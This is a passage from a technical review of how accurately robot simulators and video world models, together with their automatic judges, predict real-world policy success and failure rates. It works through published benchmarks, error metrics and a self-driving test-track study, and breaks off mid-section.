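The average correlation is almost the same for the two groups of tasks, 0.90 and 0.92, but the average error is 36 points in the first group and 9 in the second. A developer who saw only the correlations could not tell that the simulated failure rates were fairly accurate for putting a marker in a cup and very inaccurate for stacking dishes. In the stacking task, two policies never failed on the real robot but failed in 66% and 36% of simulated trials, and MMRV was still 0.

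The first group's tasks have more steps, and a small error in the copy can put a policy in a position it never saw in training. The developers therefore tried starting simulated trials partway through, for instance with the drawer already open. This raised the average r for these three tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 and, by the published figures, halved the average error to 17 points. But they compared the shortened simulated task with the full real one. The simulator had been underestimating success rates, and the easier task offset this, so the closer match doesn't mean the simulator became better at predicting failures.

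The bias also depends on what the policy learned from. For the same three tasks, *SimFoundry* reports results for π0 and π0.5 after fine-tuning on real demonstrations, simulated ones or both. These are the averages over the two models and three tasks:

| Fine-tuning data | Real success | Simulated success | Mean bias error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 63% | 21% | −0.42 |
| Simulated | 39% | 51% | +0.11 |
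| Both | 91% | 62% | −0.29 |

Policies do better in the setting they were trained in, whether simulated or real. The developers also picked each simulation-trained version by its simulated score, which tends to inflate that score. Someone using simulated scores to choose between the first two rows would pick the policy that does worse in reality. On the drawer task, the π0.5 version trained on real data succeeded in 60% of real trials and 20% of simulated ones, while the version trained on simulated data succeeded in 20% of real trials and 60% of simulated ones. The ranking scores above came from policies that had learned the tasks from real data, so they don't cover a choice between real-trained and simulation-trained versions.

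A simpler policy, trained only in simulation to throw away trash with a different two-armed robot, did even worse, succeeding in 97% of simulated trials but none of the real ones. Adding varied simulated objects to its training raised real success to as much as 45%, while simulated success stayed at 97% or 98%.

### Which way the errors go

*SimFoundry* also tested its 29 combinations of policy and task in scenes built with PolaRiS. The comparison wasn't fair, because it left out the extra training that PolaRiS needs and the testers were comparing a rival system with their own. But it gives ordinary success rates for PolaRiS. The errors below are in percentage points.

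| Simulator | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| YUBI-Real2Sim | 31 | Not published |
| DREAM | About 6 to 12 | About −6 to −12 |
| PolaRiS, without extra training | 39 | −36 |
| SimFoundry, fine-tuned policies | 36 | −36 |
| SimFoundry, general policies | 9 | −1 |

So simulations in scanned scenes usually underestimate the success rates of policies trained on real images, but not always. SimFoundry slightly overestimated success on two tasks, and YUBI-Real2Sim overestimated one cup policy by 39 points. The errors can also be small. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* reports simulated success rates close to the real ones, using a simulator that can handle soft objects such as rope.

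A 10% failure rate in simulation can be treated as an upper limit on the real failure rate only if the simulator includes the ways in which the real robot fails. DREAM simulates physics only for the robot, the movable objects and a flat ground. The rest of the room is a picture, so the simulated arm can pass straight through a lamp beside the table. A policy could fail often in this simulator because the images look unfamiliar, but none of those failures would come from knocking over the lamp, as the real arm might.

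## Three benchmarks compared under changed conditions

Most of the results so far come from developers testing their own simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, from June 2026, instead compares three existing benchmarks using the same policies and the same real trials. It also examines whether the same changes hurt a policy's performance in simulation and on the robot.

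The first benchmark is SIMPLER. *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second, which has 170 tasks at three levels of difficulty. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third, which has 15 kinds of perturbation and more than 3,500 objects, and is modelled on DROID, a widely used robot-arm platform. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, the researchers replayed three recorded motions and adjusted the friction and inertia of its joints.

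REALM has an advantage over SIMPLER because the real trials in *A Practical Recipe* also used the DROID platform, while SIMPLER was built for two other robots. SIMPLER also can't supply the wrist-camera images that most recent VLA policies use.

The researchers tested π0, π0.5, a variant called π0-FAST, and two versions of Nvidia's GR00T, N1.6 and N1.7. The nine tabletop tasks included picking up objects, rotating them and opening things. Each policy faced four kinds of perturbation:

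- vision: blur, contrast and lighting
- layout: the positions of objects
- language: the wording of the instruction
- unseen objects: something new to pick up or move

The researchers ran 20 simulated trials and five real ones for every combination of policy, task and condition, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. SIMPLER has no set of unseen objects, and the researchers left out its two rotation tasks for lack of training data.

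### How well each benchmark ranked the policies

Each cell gives the Spearman correlation with the real ranking, followed by MMRV.

| Perturbation | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.000 / 0.188 | 0.700 / 0.102 | 0.600 / 0.046 |
| Layout | 0.800 / 0.016 | 0.300 / 0.056 | 0.900 / 0.008 |
| Language | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.200 / 0.226 | 0.600 / 0.042 |
| Unseen objects | 0.500 / 0.035 | – | 0.700 / 0.023 |
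| Average | 0.575 / 0.060 | 0.400 / 0.128 | 0.700 / 0.030 |

REALM has the best averages, but it leads VLA-Arena only because of the vision condition. Without that condition, VLA-Arena would be slightly ahead, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.77 against 0.73 and an MMRV of 0.017 against 0.024. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed, but no better than chance when the images changed. A benchmark's average is therefore a poor guide to how far its rankings can be trusted under a particular kind of change.

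The ranking on the real robot also depends on the type of change. GR00T N1.7 ranked first under vision changes but fourth under language changes. The later conference version of *VLA-Arena* reports that rankings also change between difficulty levels within a single simulator.

For a developer who only wants the best policy, REALM and VLA-Arena were equally useful. Both ranked π0.5 first under all four perturbations, and it came first on the real robot under three of them. Always choosing π0.5 without running a simulator would have worked just as well.

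*A Practical Recipe* has no table of the success rates behind these scores, but the MMRV values give some of the gaps between policies. Under layout changes, REALM's only mistake was to swap π0 and GR00T N1.7. If the real gap between them is g, then

MMRV = (g + g + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.008, so g = 0.02

Each policy has five real runs on each of nine tasks, or 45 per condition, so a gap of two percentage points is about one success. A gap that small may not mean REALM's result is wrong.

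Chance can also make a simulator look better than it is. REALM's MMRV under language changes implies that π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.7 were within about eight points of each other on the robot. The standard deviation of the difference between two success rates from 45 runs each can be as much as 10 points. VLA-Arena's perfect score therefore came from matching a real-world ranking that could easily change if the trials were repeated.

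Some mistakes are too large to explain this way. SIMPLER ranked GR00T N1.6 above π0 under language changes, although its MMRV implies that π0 was at least 28 points better on the robot. VLA-Arena ranked π0-FAST second under vision changes, but π0-FAST came last on the robot, about 30 points behind the leader.

Five policies are also too few for a precise correlation. A random ordering of five would have a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. *RoboLab* (2026), which presents another simulated benchmark, reports a perfect Spearman correlation with real results from RoboArena, but for only four policies. A random ordering of four would match the real ranking one time in 24. The real results were Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons and measure only relative performance, so they don't provide failure rates to compare with a simulator's.

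### Whether the same changes do the damage

A simulator can also help find a policy's weaknesses by ranking the conditions it is tested under. This is an established use of simulation, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) cites earlier work in which such rankings correlated well with reality. *A Practical Recipe* compares weaknesses using the normalised sensitivity score described earlier, (best − S)/(best − worst). The score is 0 for the perturbation that hurts a policy least and 1 for the one that hurts it most, however often the policy fails.

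These are the averages over the five policies:

| | Vision | Layout | Language | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.679 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.644 | 0.473 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0.297 |

REALM correctly ranks the four perturbations by harm. In VLA-Arena, layout changes did the most damage to every policy, and unseen objects did much less damage than on the robot. A tester with time for only a few real trials could decide from REALM's result to test unseen objects. But each condition's score is an average over nine tasks, so the tester could not use it to identify a single object that causes most of the failures.

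REALM's scores differ from the real ones by 0.110 on average, but this figure overstates its accuracy. The formula always gives each policy a 0 and a 1, so a simulator that identifies the least and most harmful perturbations automatically gets half of the 20 scores right. For layout and language, REALM's average error is about 0.22. The score would also be undefined for a policy that succeeded in every run under every perturbation, because the formula would divide zero by zero, which is a serious limitation for anyone interested in very reliable policies.

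Sedlacek and colleagues measured the effect of a perturbation in a way that keeps its size. They took the root mean square of the change in performance over M policies and T tasks:

RMSD(d) = √[ (1/MT) Σₘ Σₜ (Q_d,m,t − Q_default,m,t)² ]

Q is the average progress through the steps of a task, from 0 to 1. In about 4,000 simulated runs of each of three policies, unseen objects had the largest effect, followed by moving the target object, while lighting, blur and contrast had the smallest. The measure of effect distinguishes a perturbation that lowers progress by 0.02 from one that lowers it by 0.50. However, it ignores the direction of the change, and some shifts in camera position increased progress.

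*REALM* compares simulation with reality using nearly 800 pairs of runs, covering three policies, seven tasks and five perturbations. The simulated scores were close to the real ones, which is better evidence of absolute agreement than a high correlation alone. But these scores, like those in *PolaRiS*, give partial credit, so their close agreement doesn't mean that the failure rates agree.

Some of the differences between the benchmarks come from the choice of perturbations rather than the physics or the images. *A Practical Recipe* considered REALM's original layout test too weak because it changed only the objects around the target. The paper moved the target as well, so the layout result partly reflects its own version of the benchmark. For unseen objects, it used each simulator's own selection, so VLA-Arena's low score there could mean that its new objects are easier to grasp.

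They also argue that simulators which rank policies better tend to match the policies' weaknesses better. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three simulators, which would fall in the same order on both measures by chance one time in six.

### Replacing the banana

The objects in matching tasks differed across the simulators, which might have explained some of the ranking differences. The researchers tested this in REALM on the task with the worst match, putting a banana in a box. They replaced the banana with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, and gave the policies a little extra training for each object. The policies' success rates changed, but their ranking stayed the same.

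They conclude that the simulator's realism matters more for ranking policies than the exact object does. The test supports only part of this. It shows that the ranking can stay the same when the object changes, but it covers one task and mostly long, thin foods, and it didn't vary the simulator's realism.

The same result is discouraging for predicting failures. If swapping a carrot for a cucumber changes the success rate, a failure rate measured with one object can't simply be applied to the other, even in the same simulator and with policies adapted to each object.

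### Training the policies for the simulator

REALM predicted the real ranking better after the researchers fine-tuned the policies on demonstrations recorded in REALM. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. The average error in the sensitivity scores fell from 0.110 to 0.041.

Fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task helped, and ten gave the best overall match. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the match in sensitivity was worse than with no fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the policies had overfitted to the individual tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as new wording.

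*PolaRiS* reports a similar pattern, in which a few hundred training steps improved the correlation considerably but training for too long reduced it. Demonstrations of the test tasks also worked slightly less well than demonstrations of other tasks in the same scenes, possibly because the policies overfitted to them sooner. *A Practical Recipe* used demonstrations of the test tasks and compared the different amounts of data against the same real results. The best amount may therefore look somewhat better than it would with new policies, as with the settings chosen in the Habitat study.

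As with *PolaRiS*, the simulated results come from the fine-tuned version of each policy, π′, and the real ones from the original, π. The researchers report no new real trials of π′. The higher correlation suggests that fine-tuning mostly left the policies in the same order, but fine-tuning didn't raise every success rate. For example, policies in the π0 family did worse on cube stacking afterwards. Even if π′ failed as often in simulation as π did in reality, the two rates might not have matched if π′ had been fine-tuned on a different number of demonstrations.

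Fine-tuning can also hide the failures a tester is looking for. Suppose π often picks up the wrong object when an instruction is worded unusually. After enough practice on a single task, the fine-tuned π′ may always reach for the right object, whatever the instruction says. The simulator would then show almost no language failures, but π would still have them on the robot. The simplest remedy is to run π′ on the robot too and deploy it if it passes.

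In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared four methods for teaching robots from videos of people. They trained one policy with simulated robot demonstrations for the simulator and a separate policy with real ones for the robot. Across four tasks, r was 0.89, the Spearman correlation was 0.85 and MMRV was 0.06. These scores support using the simulator to choose a training method, which is what they built it for.

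A particular policy's failure rate can differ greatly from its method's average, because the same method can produce policies of very different quality. One method averaged 61% success at stacking bowls in simulation, but when Xiao and colleagues trained it three times from different random seeds, the resulting policies' success rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. With about 30 trials per policy, chance in the trials alone would produce a standard deviation of only about nine points.

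## Video models used as simulators

Most of the simulators described so far rely on a physics engine, which needs a shape, a mass and a friction value for every object the robot touches. A video model is a neural network that needs none of these. It has learned from recordings what usually happens next, and it outputs camera images.

### Generating the next images

A test starts from real images taken by the robot's cameras. The policy looks at them and plans a short series of motions. The video model takes the same images and the planned robot poses, and generates the frames that the cameras would probably record if the robot moved that way. The policy then receives the newest generated frame and plans again, and the loop continues until time runs out. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, a comparison of seven video models, describe a step of this loop roughly as follows:

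next images ~ M(images so far, robot states so far, actions so far, instruction)

The sign ~ means the model M draws one possible future at random. The same start and actions can therefore lead to success in one run and failure in another, so Zbinden and colleagues ran their surgical simulator three times from each starting frame.

A video model has no explicit record of how many objects are on the table or how heavy they are. This helps with materials such as living tissue, which are very hard to describe with equations, but it also means that nothing prevents a cup from vanishing. Mistakes can also grow, because each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next. In 40-second tests by Ma and colleagues, several general-purpose video models began plausibly before the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity.

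The simulator also has to track the robot's joint positions. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding up the policy's velocity commands. A real arm stops when it runs into a table, but the calculated positions keep changing as commanded, so the policy receives the wrong joint positions.

Some tests do not show the policy the images that the simulator generates. HF-WM, the simulator in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, received only the first image and the policy's sequence of actions for each session. Its success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. Accurate prediction is easier in this setup because flaws in the generated images cannot affect the policy's actions. However, a developer with a new policy would first need its actions, presumably from running it on the robot.

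### Google DeepMind's Veo simulator

In December 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the largest closed-loop tests. The researchers further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings. Their robot had two arms and four cameras, and they tiled the four views into a single picture so that the model would generate them together and keep them consistent.

They tested eight versions of one VLA policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. The 80 combinations of scene and instruction differed in object positions, clutter and backdrop, and some instructions contained typos or were in Spanish. For each combination, the simulator started from the first frame of the real run and generated eight seconds of video, which people scored as a success or failure. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including the tests under changed conditions described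 below.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the simulator ranked the eight policy versions accurately. Its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower. The paper plots the rates but does not give the average gap or any other figure that a developer could use to adjust a predicted failure rate.

The researchers refer to their list of limitations for an explanation, but the list doesn't single out a cause. One plausible cause is contact with small objects, which they say remains difficult to simulate. In one of their examples, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. If an object like that spoils a run, the run counts as a failure of the policy. The eight-second limit could also lower the simulated success rate if the real robot had longer to finish. People scored the videos, so an automatic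 judge can't be the cause.

The researchers also changed the scenes in four ways: a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. They used an image editor to make each change in the overhead view, and another version of Veo 2 to generate matching views from the other cameras. Then they built the same scenes in reality.

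The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would do the most harm to Policy A, which had done best in the ordinary tests, and that background changes would do the second most. Across the four changes, MMRV was 0.06 and r was 0.86, and predicted success was again too low. If the MMRV comes from just two conditions ranked in the wrong order, their real success rates differed by about 12 percentage points, since (0.12 + 0.12 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.06. With only four points, unrelated, normally distributed values would give an r of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time.

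The videos also helped explain the failures. For example, when told to pick up an unfamiliar brush, Policy A reached for a familiar banana instead. A developer can respond by collecting more training data with new objects, even if the predicted failure rate is wrong.

The researchers also compared five of the policy's versions under each change. The predictions were most useful for changed backgrounds and distracting toys. With unfamiliar objects, every version did so badly that there was little difference to detect.

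All eight versions came from the same model family and robot data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video model.

### A surgical simulator with a measured bias

The surgical simulator Cosmos-Surg-dVRK made the opposite error. The policies tested in it had to pick up a needle, hand it from one gripper to the other, pass it through a practice pad and tie a knot. Zbinden and colleagues report the bias alongside the ranking scores, so readers can see how much the two can diverge. They also trained a version of the simulator without recordings of failed attempts. The correlations and MMRVs here are averages over the four tasks.

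| Recordings used for training | Who scored the videos | Mean bias error (95% interval) | Pearson r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | People | +0.140 (0.081 to 0.199) | 0.707 | 0.129 |
| Successes and failures | Video classifier | +0.153 (0.093 to 0.213) | 0.666 | 0.096 |
| Successes only | People | +0.325 (0.262 to 0.388) | 0.617 | 0.146 |

Leaving out the failures more than doubled the bias but barely changed MMRV. With a bias of 0.325, a policy that succeeds half the time in reality would typically appear to succeed in more than 80% of its runs. Yet the version without failures had a better (lower) MMRV than the full one for handing over the needle (0.183 versus 0.217) and tying the knot (0.017 versus 0.050). Its MMRV was the same for picking up the needle and worse only for passing it through the pad. With ten real trials per policy and task, these differences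 in MMRV could easily be chance, so a developer who looked only at MMRV would have seen little reason to record failures. The two bias intervals, however, don't overlap.

This is probably because a model trained only on successful grasps tends to complete every grasp it starts. The full version still sometimes completes a grasp that should fail. Less often, it makes the reverse mistake and shows a needle falling out of a gripper that had held it properly.

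Subtracting 0.14 from every simulated rate would remove the average bias but not the errors on individual policies. If the published interval is the usual one for an average over 24 pairs of success rates, those errors have a standard deviation of about 0.14. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the success rate measured over ten real trials has a standard deviation of 0.16, so chance alone could account for most of the spread. It is therefore unclear from these data whether the same correction would work for every policy.

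Zbinden and colleagues also tried steps of a gallbladder removal on pig tissue. One policy succeeded in seven of nine real trials and eight of nine simulated ones. The rates are close, but with only nine real trials, the policy's true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

Other video models have also overestimated how well policies perform. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two models made three tabletop tasks look easier than they were on the robot, although one had better r and MMRV than the other. Each real score came from only five runs.

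*DreamTrue* (2026) shows where such errors can concentrate. The researchers used 240 recorded action sequences from RoboTwin, a physics simulator, and compared the outcomes there with those in generated videos, so no real robot was involved. For a standard video model, the best-fitting line was

success in video = 0.087 + 0.919 × success in RoboTwin

According to this line, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed in about 9% of videos, while a policy that always succeeds would get almost exactly the right score. The model tended to show grasps succeeding when they should have failed. DreamTrue, the researchers' improved model, reduced the mean absolute error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Its average bias was only 0.4 points because most of the remaining errors cancelled out.

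Video models can therefore err in either direction, and a developer can't assume that a low simulated failure rate is a cautious estimate.

### Errors of automatic judges

A physics simulator tracks the position of every object, so a short program can check whether the robot succeeded. A video model produces only pixels, so a person or another model has to judge success from the video. People are slow at this, so many developers use a vision-language model (VLM), which can answer questions about images or video.

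Suppose the judge accepts a share u of the videos that really show a success and a share v of those that show a failure. If the policy succeeds in a share T of the videos, the judge reports a success rate of

J = uT + v(1 − T) = v + (u − v)T

If u and v are the same for every policy and u is larger than v, this is a rising straight line, so apart from random error the judge changes neither the order nor the correlation. The rates themselves can be badly wrong. Here are the results for an invented judge that accepts 95% of successes and 30% of failures:

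| True failure rate in the videos | Failure rate reported by the judge |
|---|---|
| 80% | 57% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 10% | 11.5% |
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% |

The judge makes poor policies look better and reliable policies look worse. For the last two policies, nearly all the reported failures are successes that the judge mislabeled, which hides a tenfold difference in how often the two policies fail.

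Existing judges make errors of this size. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. Judges did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to answer "success".

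Balanced accuracy determines how much a judge shrinks the gap between two policies, because

u − v = 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1

With a judge that scores 0.77, a real gap of ten points shrinks to 5.4 points, and a tester needs roughly three and a half times as many videos to detect it as with a perfect judge. At 0.60, the gap shrinks to two points, and the tester needs about 25 times as many. A weak judge can still rank policies if the tester can generate enough videos. More videos will not correct the estimated failure rate, however, because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes in all of them.

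*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 to judge videos of four policies on a two-armed robot. On three tasks, the average MMRV was 0.044 and the average r was 0.942, compared with 0.261 and 0.411 for a physics simulator. Its stated aim is to preserve the ranking, not to reproduce each policy's behaviour exactly, and these scores are good for that aim.

*RoboWorld* shows that scores can rank policies accurately even when they are too high. Jeon and colleagues ran eight policies from the starting images of RoboArena's real trials and generated 4,186 videos. GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5, giving partial credit when the video broke down after the robot had made progress. The policies' scores correlated closely with the real leaderboard (r = 0.989, Spearman = 0.970). But on about 100 videos that the researchers also scored, GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher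 on average. It sometimes reported success or near success when almost nothing in the scene had changed.

The extra point would mislead anyone who read the scores as probabilities. The correlation r was still 0.944 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and 0.901 when GPT-4o could answer only "success" or "failure". A correlation of 0.901 is still useful for choosing a policy, but *RoboWorld* does not report the error in the success rates.

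The same judge can also be much more accurate on one set of recordings than on another. Navasardyan and colleagues note that GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 in an earlier study on recordings of one robot policy, RT-1, but it scored 0.69 in their broader test. Both tests used recordings of real robots or physics simulators, and generated videos may contain distortions that the judge has never been given.

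A judge can get the ranking wrong when the policies fail in different ways. Suppose one policy succeeds in 70% of videos and its failures are obvious, so the judge marks only 5% of them as successes. Another succeeds in 60% but often stops just short of the goal, and the judge marks half of its failures as successes. If the judge correctly marks 95% of each policy's successes, the measured success rates are 68% for the first policy and 77% for the second.

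Success can be hard to judge in videos of surgical robots, because a needle held slightly wrong can look like one held correctly. Zbinden and colleagues trained their own classifier on 2,310 labelled clips. Its intraclass correlation with human scores was 0.836, slightly above the 0.811 between the two human scorers, so it judged the videos about as reliably as a person. The videos themselves can still be wrong. When the video model turns a failed grasp into a convincing success, even a perfect classifier will report a success.

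Developers also have to decide how to score a run when its video becomes physically impossible. The surgical classifier counts the run as a failure if this happens before the task is complete. A more cautious option is to report a range, as *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* does for faults in physics simulators. If 70 of 100 runs succeed and 12 of the other 30 break down, the success rate without those breakdowns would lie between 70% and 82%, assuming the tester has caught every breakdown.

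A tester who knows u and v can rearrange the formula above to get T = (J − v)/(u − v). But this fails when the judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that check software agents handling transactions, points out that no reweighting can then recover the true rate, and that independent human checks are necessary. The same problem could arise when testing a very reliable robot policy.

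A video model can predict the correct success rate and still get individual runs wrong. If the real robot succeeds from five of ten starting positions and the model predicts success from the other five, both rates are 50% but every prediction is wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore scored whether each generated run ended like its real counterpart. A run scored 3 for the right outcome in a clean video, 2 for the right outcome in a flawed video, and 1 or 0 for the wrong outcome. They also trained an automatic judge, which gave the same score as people for 87.8% of videos and was within one level for 99.2%. However, a one-level difference can still be a serious error, because a score of 1 means the prediction was wrong and a score of 2 means it was right.

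### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Google DeepMind also used its simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. Tests with knives, hot objects or people's hands can be too risky on a real robot, but an image editor can add these hazards to a picture. The researchers generated pairs of scenes and instructions, then used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to select those with a hazard and an ambiguous request, where the safe action depended on both the picture and the words.

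In one scene, Policy A was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

This is strong evidence that the policy has these weaknesses, and a developer should fix them without waiting for an estimate of how often they cause failures. Finding them doesn't require accurate success rates either. To show that a gripper is heading for a hand, the simulator only has to get the policy's choice of motion right, and doesn't have to predict the force of the contact or whether the screen would break.

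The probability of such a failure is a different quantity. If situation s occurs in a share w(s) of real runs and the policy fails in it with probability f(s), the overall failure probability is

p = Σₛ w(s) f(s)

Finding a failure and reproducing it on the robot shows that f(s) is above zero for one situation. It gives no information about w(s), which depends on how often people leave scissors on a laptop and then ask a robot to close it.

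Suppose a search produced 200 hazardous scenes and the policy behaved unsafely in 30 of them. That 15% rate would apply to the mix of scenes the search produced. If the mix and the policy's behaviour were the same in reality, such scenes would cause 15 unsafe runs in 100,000 if they made up one in 1,000 real runs, but only 0.15 if they made up one in 100,000. Importance sampling could correct for the difference, but it requires knowing how often each kind of scene really occurs, which nobody knows for scenes invented with an image editor. The Google DeepMind report gives examples of unsafe behaviour but not the number of scenes tested or the share that led to unsafe behaviour.

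A search that finds no unsafe behaviour has a similar limitation. If 300 random scenes from the generator produced none, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the policy is unsafe in less than about 1% of such scenes in the simulator, but not how often it is unsafe in a real kitchen.

Rebuilding only the scenes that looked dangerous shows that some predicted failures are real. To learn how many failures the simulator misses, testers would also have to rebuild a sample of the scenes that looked safe. The simulator probably misses more of the failures that depend on contact, such as a glass slipping from the gripper, because the video model is weakest at simulating contact.

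*WorldEval* goes further and proposes, from a single example, detecting dangerous actions by checking whether the generated video collapses into a mosaic. In that example, a policy on the real robot unexpectedly raised both arms straight up, and the corresponding video collapsed. But a collapse shows only that the video model failed to turn the policy's output into a coherent video. The video might also collapse for a harmless but unusual motion, or stay clear for a familiar motion towards a person's hand. Measuring how well the detector works would require counting how often videos collapse for safe and for dangerous actions.

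## Simulated failures repeated on real cars and robot arms

Besides comparing success rates, testers can set up the same scenario in simulation and in reality and record whether the system fails in each. A failure that happens only in simulation is a false alarm, and one that happens only in reality is a missed failure.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios once in simulation and once on the real robot, with these invented results:

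| | Fails in reality | Succeeds in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Succeeds in simulation | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The failure rate is 5% in both, because the two kinds of error cancel:

simulated rate − real rate = (false alarms − missed failures) / scenarios = (40 − 40) / 1,000 = 0

But the simulator missed 40 of the 50 real failures, so its recall, the share of real failures that also happen in simulation, is only 20%. Its precision, the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality, is also 20%. The simulated and real outcomes agree in 92% of scenarios, which is lower than the 95% agreement of a simulator in which nothing ever failed.

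If a developer fixed all 50 simulated failures and changed nothing else, the simulated failure rate would drop to zero, but the real failure rate would only drop from 5% to 4%.

### A self-driving car on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for dangerous scenarios in simulation and then repeated some of them with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's open-source driving program Apollo. The simulator contained a detailed 3D copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California.

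In every scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. The scenarios differ in how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The researchers simulated 1,294 random combinations, spread evenly over those ranges. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so at that limit the centre of a pedestrian directly in front of the car would be only 0.4 metres from the bumper. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe.

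They picked seven combinations to repeat on the track: two that were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2), three that were safe but had settings close to unsafe ones (M1 to M3), and two with only safe neighbours (S1 and S2). A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. About eight people needed half a day to set everything up, and then 10 to 15 minutes for each run.

| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
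|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. The other three runs were safe, so they were false alarms. Of the 15 runs of the other tests, 14 (93.3%) were safe and one was a missed failure.

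This is good evidence that simulation can find dangerous tests. If the simulated and real results were unrelated, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling in F1 and F2 would be less than 1%. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although repeats of the same test are not quite independent. The track tests could reveal missed failures as well as false alarms because they included scenarios that had looked safe in simulation, whereas Google DeepMind rebuilt hazardous scenes that it had found with its Veo simulator.

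The failure that simulation missed was in the first run of M3, a very near miss in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. M3 had the second-largest simulated distance of the seven tests, larger than S1's. Simulated distance separated the two unsafe tests from the rest but didn't show which of the other five was riskiest. Across those five, the Spearman correlation between simulated distance and average track distance is −0.2.

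However, no fixed verdict for each test could have matched the track results better. F1 was unsafe in two runs and safe in two, so either verdict would be wrong twice. The best verdict would still be wrong once for F2 and once for M3, which makes four errors, the same number the simulator made. All the disagreement in this table therefore comes from differences between track runs of the same test. Describing M3 accurately requires a probability that it is unsafe, which a single simulated run can't provide.

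Part of this variation arose because the platform couldn't start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the timings from the track. On a measure that combines metres and seconds, the car's real and simulated paths differed by about 1 on average, but by 5 to 11 at the worst moment. The run that ended in a collision had the largest deviation. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

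The repeated simulations also differed from each other, by up to 3.7 at the worst moment. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The researchers suggest that widely varying results in a test may mean the driving software is undesirably sensitive.

The unsafe runs had different causes. The collision in F1 happened after Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the other unsafe run of F1, Apollo kept switching between yielding and going first, which probably also caused three other unsafe runs. In the remaining unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. A developer who saw only "unsafe in both" wouldn't know which part to repair.

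### Why the track runs give no failure rate

Six of the 23 track runs (26%) were unsafe, but that rate depends mostly on which tests the researchers chose. More than a third of the runs repeated scenarios from the 2% that were unsafe in simulation.

The obvious remedy is to weight the two groups by how common they were in simulation:

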